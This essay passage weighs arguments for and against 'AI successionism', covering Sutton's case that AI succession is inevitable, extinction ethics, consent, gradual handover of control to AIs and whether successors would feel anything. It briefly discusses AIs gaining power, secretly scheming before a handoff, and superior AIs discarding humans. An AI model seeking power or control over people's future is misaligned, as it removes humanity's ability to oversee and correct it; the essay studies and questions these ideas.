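Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls people with such views "AI successionists". The best known is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, and is famous for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the episode *Richard Sutton*, that succession to AI or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable, for four reasons:

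1. Nobody can impose a single plan on humanity, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Even if Sutton is right about all four, this shows only that succession will happen, and he says some of the possible outcomes are bad. He welcomes it for separate reasons. He sees the change from life that copies itself to designed intelligence as one of the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He thinks we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified because they aren't us.

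Patel objected that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human too, and we would be very worried if we expected the next generation to be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have never had much control over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks humanity's situation is "pretty bad". This is a reason to want some change, but it doesn't show whether replacing humanity with AI would be an improvement.

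Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Many people would agree with him about DNA and still object to an AI killing them.

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research company and hosts a podcast on the subject, is more selective about what should replace us. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton, he describes the aim as working out how to "define and create a worthy successor". Another episode, *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, is part of a series on which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". By this standard, an AI would not be a worthy successor just because it defeated us. But people would have to agree on what makes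 a successor worthy, and they have never agreed on what makes a human life go well.

Some statements are harder to interpret. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. Read literally, the post describes what would count as a success for humanity but leaves open whether humans would still exist.

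### Killing people and having no children

Nearly everyone agrees that an AI killing us all would be terrible, because people would suffer and die early. They disagree about whether humanity's absence afterwards would also be bad, which affects how much gradual replacement differs from the switch.

Some people think extinction can be bad only because of how it happens. Jan Narveson thought creating happy people was neutral, so for him there would be nothing wrong with everyone freely deciding not to have children. If an AI used good arguments to convince everyone to do this, and our species faded away over 120 years, nothing bad would have happened on his view, but the happiness of any artificial successors would not be a reason to do it either. If the AI attacked us instead, this group could say that the attack was even worse than the number of deaths suggests, because the victims couldn't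 comfort one another, as people do in ordinary disasters, by saying that it isn't the end of the world. If the AI killed everyone instantly and painlessly, the group's verdict would depend on whether death harms the person who dies, which followers of Epicurus deny.

Others think humanity's absence would be a further loss, even if everyone had chosen it. Parfit pointed to the happiness and achievements that would never exist. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought humans were the only beings we know of who can take moral responsibility, so without us there would be no morality in the world. Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, said extinction would make the dead die a second time, because nobody would remember them.

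How much of this we would lose depends on the AI. One that was happy, took responsibility for its actions and remembered us could preserve much of it. Some writers, including Greaves, define humanity's survival broadly enough to include such successors. So two people can agree that humanity must not die out even if one hopes AI will replace our species and the other would be appalled by that.

A third group thinks the world would be better without us. Some, following Schopenhauer, believe that suffering is built into life. Others point to the actual extent of poverty, violence and disease, or to the harm we have done to other species. Hardly any defend killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. People with these views generally wouldn't favour the switch, which would kill every other species on Earth and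 create a universe of new beings who could suffer. They might favour artificial successors, but only ones that suffered less than we do.

### Would anyone have to agree?

Gradual replacement could in principle consist entirely of free choices. A commenter on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* says it would be crazy to replace every human with a copy of a current AI model, which couldn't sustain itself, but can imagine people one day finding their own AI so compassionate and intelligent that they would choose it as a descendant instead of having children. This would not require anyone to consent to another person's death, whereas the black hole case would, even if almost everyone were a willing utilitarian.

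However, free choice would probably not lead to extinction. If only one person in a thousand insisted on having human children, that would be eight million people today, and if their descendants felt the same, humanity could continue indefinitely. Shiller allows for a token number of humans, so he can accept a small remnant. But anyone who wanted to replace humanity entirely would have to pressure or force those who refused, and would then face many of the same objections as the physicist.

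People can also lose control of the future without agreeing to it, even if nobody dies. Sutton told Patel it was very important that change be voluntary and not imposed. This seems to conflict with his argument that succession is inevitable, because if the most intelligent beings gain power whatever anyone wants, most people will never have a choice. A majority that wanted to refuse would presumably need some way to stop a minority from going ahead, and Sutton opposes the most obvious one, centralized control. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he prefers "decentralized cooperation" between people or machines with different goals.

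In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her, "It's not my preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative and thought it much better than everyone dying. If even a person building the technology would prefer a different outcome, it would be misleading to say that humanity had agreed to give up control.

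### What the successors would inherit

Artificial successors could inherit our books, mathematics and unfinished projects, and they could remember us, whereas the inhabitants of a child universe would get nothing from us except their existence. Tännsjö even describes replacement as part of the "continuation of humanity's history".

This makes them much better at giving people something to live for. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful. One of his reasons involves a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue in this universe after we die. Samuel Scheffler describes a cancer researcher who would lose interest in the work if humanity were about to end. Artificial beings would not need the cure, but they could finish the research, which might give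 the researcher some comfort.

A successor could inherit our knowledge without descending from us. *Why I am not a successionist* compares our evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The author would rather our real descendants spread through space, even if this happened more slowly and produced less total value. Because the llamas don't ask before sterilising the chimpanzees, the example mixes an objection about consent with one about descent. But the story would still seem sad if the chimpanzees had agreed, which suggests that people care about descent as well as consent.

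Many technologists want to keep that line of descent but change humans beyond recognition. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes these technologists, such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, from people who want separate AIs to displace us. Altman has argued that we will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time when asked whether the human race should endure. He then said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. If each of us changed slowly and willingly, it might be hard to say when humanity had ended, or whether it had, whereas with the switch both would be clear.

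A more cautious proposal is to create AI successors only as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if, for example, an incurable virus were about to wipe us out, they think a successor that could hand down what is valuable about us might be useful. Successors would be poor insurance against a hostile superintelligence, which would probably want their computers for itself. They make more sense against a virus, and creating them then would not require sacrificing humanity, which would be dying anyway.

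### Time to watch, and to stop

The physicist will never find out whether the new universe is good, whereas people who replaced themselves with AI over several generations could watch how their successors lived and change course if something went wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, not ending the human race. The post argues that we should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, which could come from how they behave when they have a chance to misbehave or from examining how they work inside. They should also be highly intelligent, good at philosophy, consistent in what they want, and willing to change their values for good reasons. Before the handoff, they should have made lower-stakes decisions well, such as those involved in running a company, and people should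 have consulted them on important decisions for a while.

The reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for taking the risk is that humans will probably waste most of the future. A world that followed a fair compromise between moral theories might have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and a world that humans ran in the usual way might have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, the best world is worth more than a hundred times as much as the one we are likely to make. These figures are explicitly guesses, and they assume that it is possible to say which world is best.

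A careful handover would be far safer than the switch, but at some point it might become just as hard to reverse. Bentham's Bulldog says we would eventually have to give AIs control over the legal system. After that, they could still change their minds, but we would have to hope they did so when we wanted.

This loss of control also means that any later decision about humanity's survival might not be ours. *Epistle to the successor*, a letter addressed to a future AI, asks it to keep humanity because it may later discover reasons for wanting us. The AI might be able to recreate Earth's living things, but this would probably take a lot of resources. The argument is sensible for an AI that is uncertain about what matters, and it applies at least as well to us while we still have the choice.

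### Room for both

Schwitzgebel's case works as an objection only because the physicist can't have both worlds. With AI, we could have both, and we can estimate how much would be lost by keeping humans as well.

Suppose artificial beings get k times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If they had all the resources, total well-being would be k times that of an all-human world. If humans keep a fraction f of the resources, the total falls by a fraction f(k − 1)/k, which is always less than f. Leaving humans 1% of the resources therefore reduces the total by less than 1%, however much happier the artificial beings are.

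A strict maximiser would still want that last 1%, which might be enormous in absolute terms, as Häggström said about Bostrom's idea of leaving us one galaxy. But anyone who gives humanity's survival even modest weight in itself can accept most of Shiller's argument and still reject extinction. His case is strongest if everyone has to live on one crowded planet. If there are resources in space, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a deal in which current human values govern the region around us and AIs use distant places to produce as much value as they can.

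Torres doubts that such an arrangement would last. Once superior beings ran the world, we would contribute nothing and take up resources they could use for purposes they thought better, so it is hard to see why they would keep us. This worry is serious if the beings care only about efficiency, but less convincing if they care about us for our own sake, as people do when they support elderly relatives who no longer work. Still, humans have driven many species extinct without hating them, so the care would have to be strong and last a very long time.

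Coexistence could be difficult even if the successors were perfectly fair. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that beings who benefit much more than we do from each unit of resources might have stronger moral claims to state aid and natural resources. The share that humans could justly claim would then shrink, even though nobody had violated anyone's rights. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel asks whether some future beings might deserve priority over us as we do over frogs. A classical utilitarian, for example, might give them priority if they were capable of vastly more happiness. We might then lose most of what we have through a series of reasonable decisions. That would be very different from what the physicist does, but it might not feel much better to the last people living on what remained.

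### Would the successors feel anything?

All of this assumes that the successors would have lives that could go well or badly. Beings that evolved in a universe with our physics would probably have feelings for much the same reasons that animals here do. We have less reason to be confident that machines would have them, so the physicist's trade is safer in this respect.

Shiller says he can't properly defend the claim that we could create conscious minds, but he sketches an argument. If artificial parts can do what neurons do, we should be able to combine them into something that acts just as we do. We attribute experiences to other animals when similar mental processes lead them to behave like us, and we could treat machines the same way. The similarity in mental processes matters because a machine that had learned to talk about joy by imitating human writing might do so whether or not it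 felt any.

An AI getting what it wants is weak evidence that replacing humanity with it would be a good trade. *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* considers defining a being as happy when it satisfies its reward function, the measure of success it was built to pursue. By that definition, an AI that wanted only paperclips would be happy in a universe full of them, but few people would consider that universe wonderful.

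If the successors felt nothing, then for anyone who cares only about well-being, replacement would be no better than extinction without successors, unless the machines later created beings who could feel. People who value knowledge and art might see some worth in theorems that unfeeling machines had proved, but those theorems would not make the machines' world a happier one.

Suppose the chance that the successors have experiences is c. Complete replacement then has an expected value of ck times that of an all-human future, so it is better by this measure only if c is greater than 1/k. If artificial lives would be five times as good, we would need to be more than 20% confident that the successors have experiences. If they would be a billion times as good, a one-in-a-million chance would be more than enough, as in Schwitzgebel's gamble. Complete replacement would also put all of the future's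 value at risk together, because successors built to the same design would probably all have experiences or all lack them.

Shiller considers it very reasonable to think that we could never know whether we had created an artificial mind. But he warns opponents not to rely on this, since a better understanding of consciousness might remove the doubt without settling the moral question. That possibility is a good reason both to look for other objections and to wait, because unlike the physicist, we have no deadline tomorrow. Replacing ourselves too early would lose a future lasting billions of years if artificial beings would feel nothing, whereas waiting a few centuries would lose only a tiny part of that future even if they really would be happier than us.
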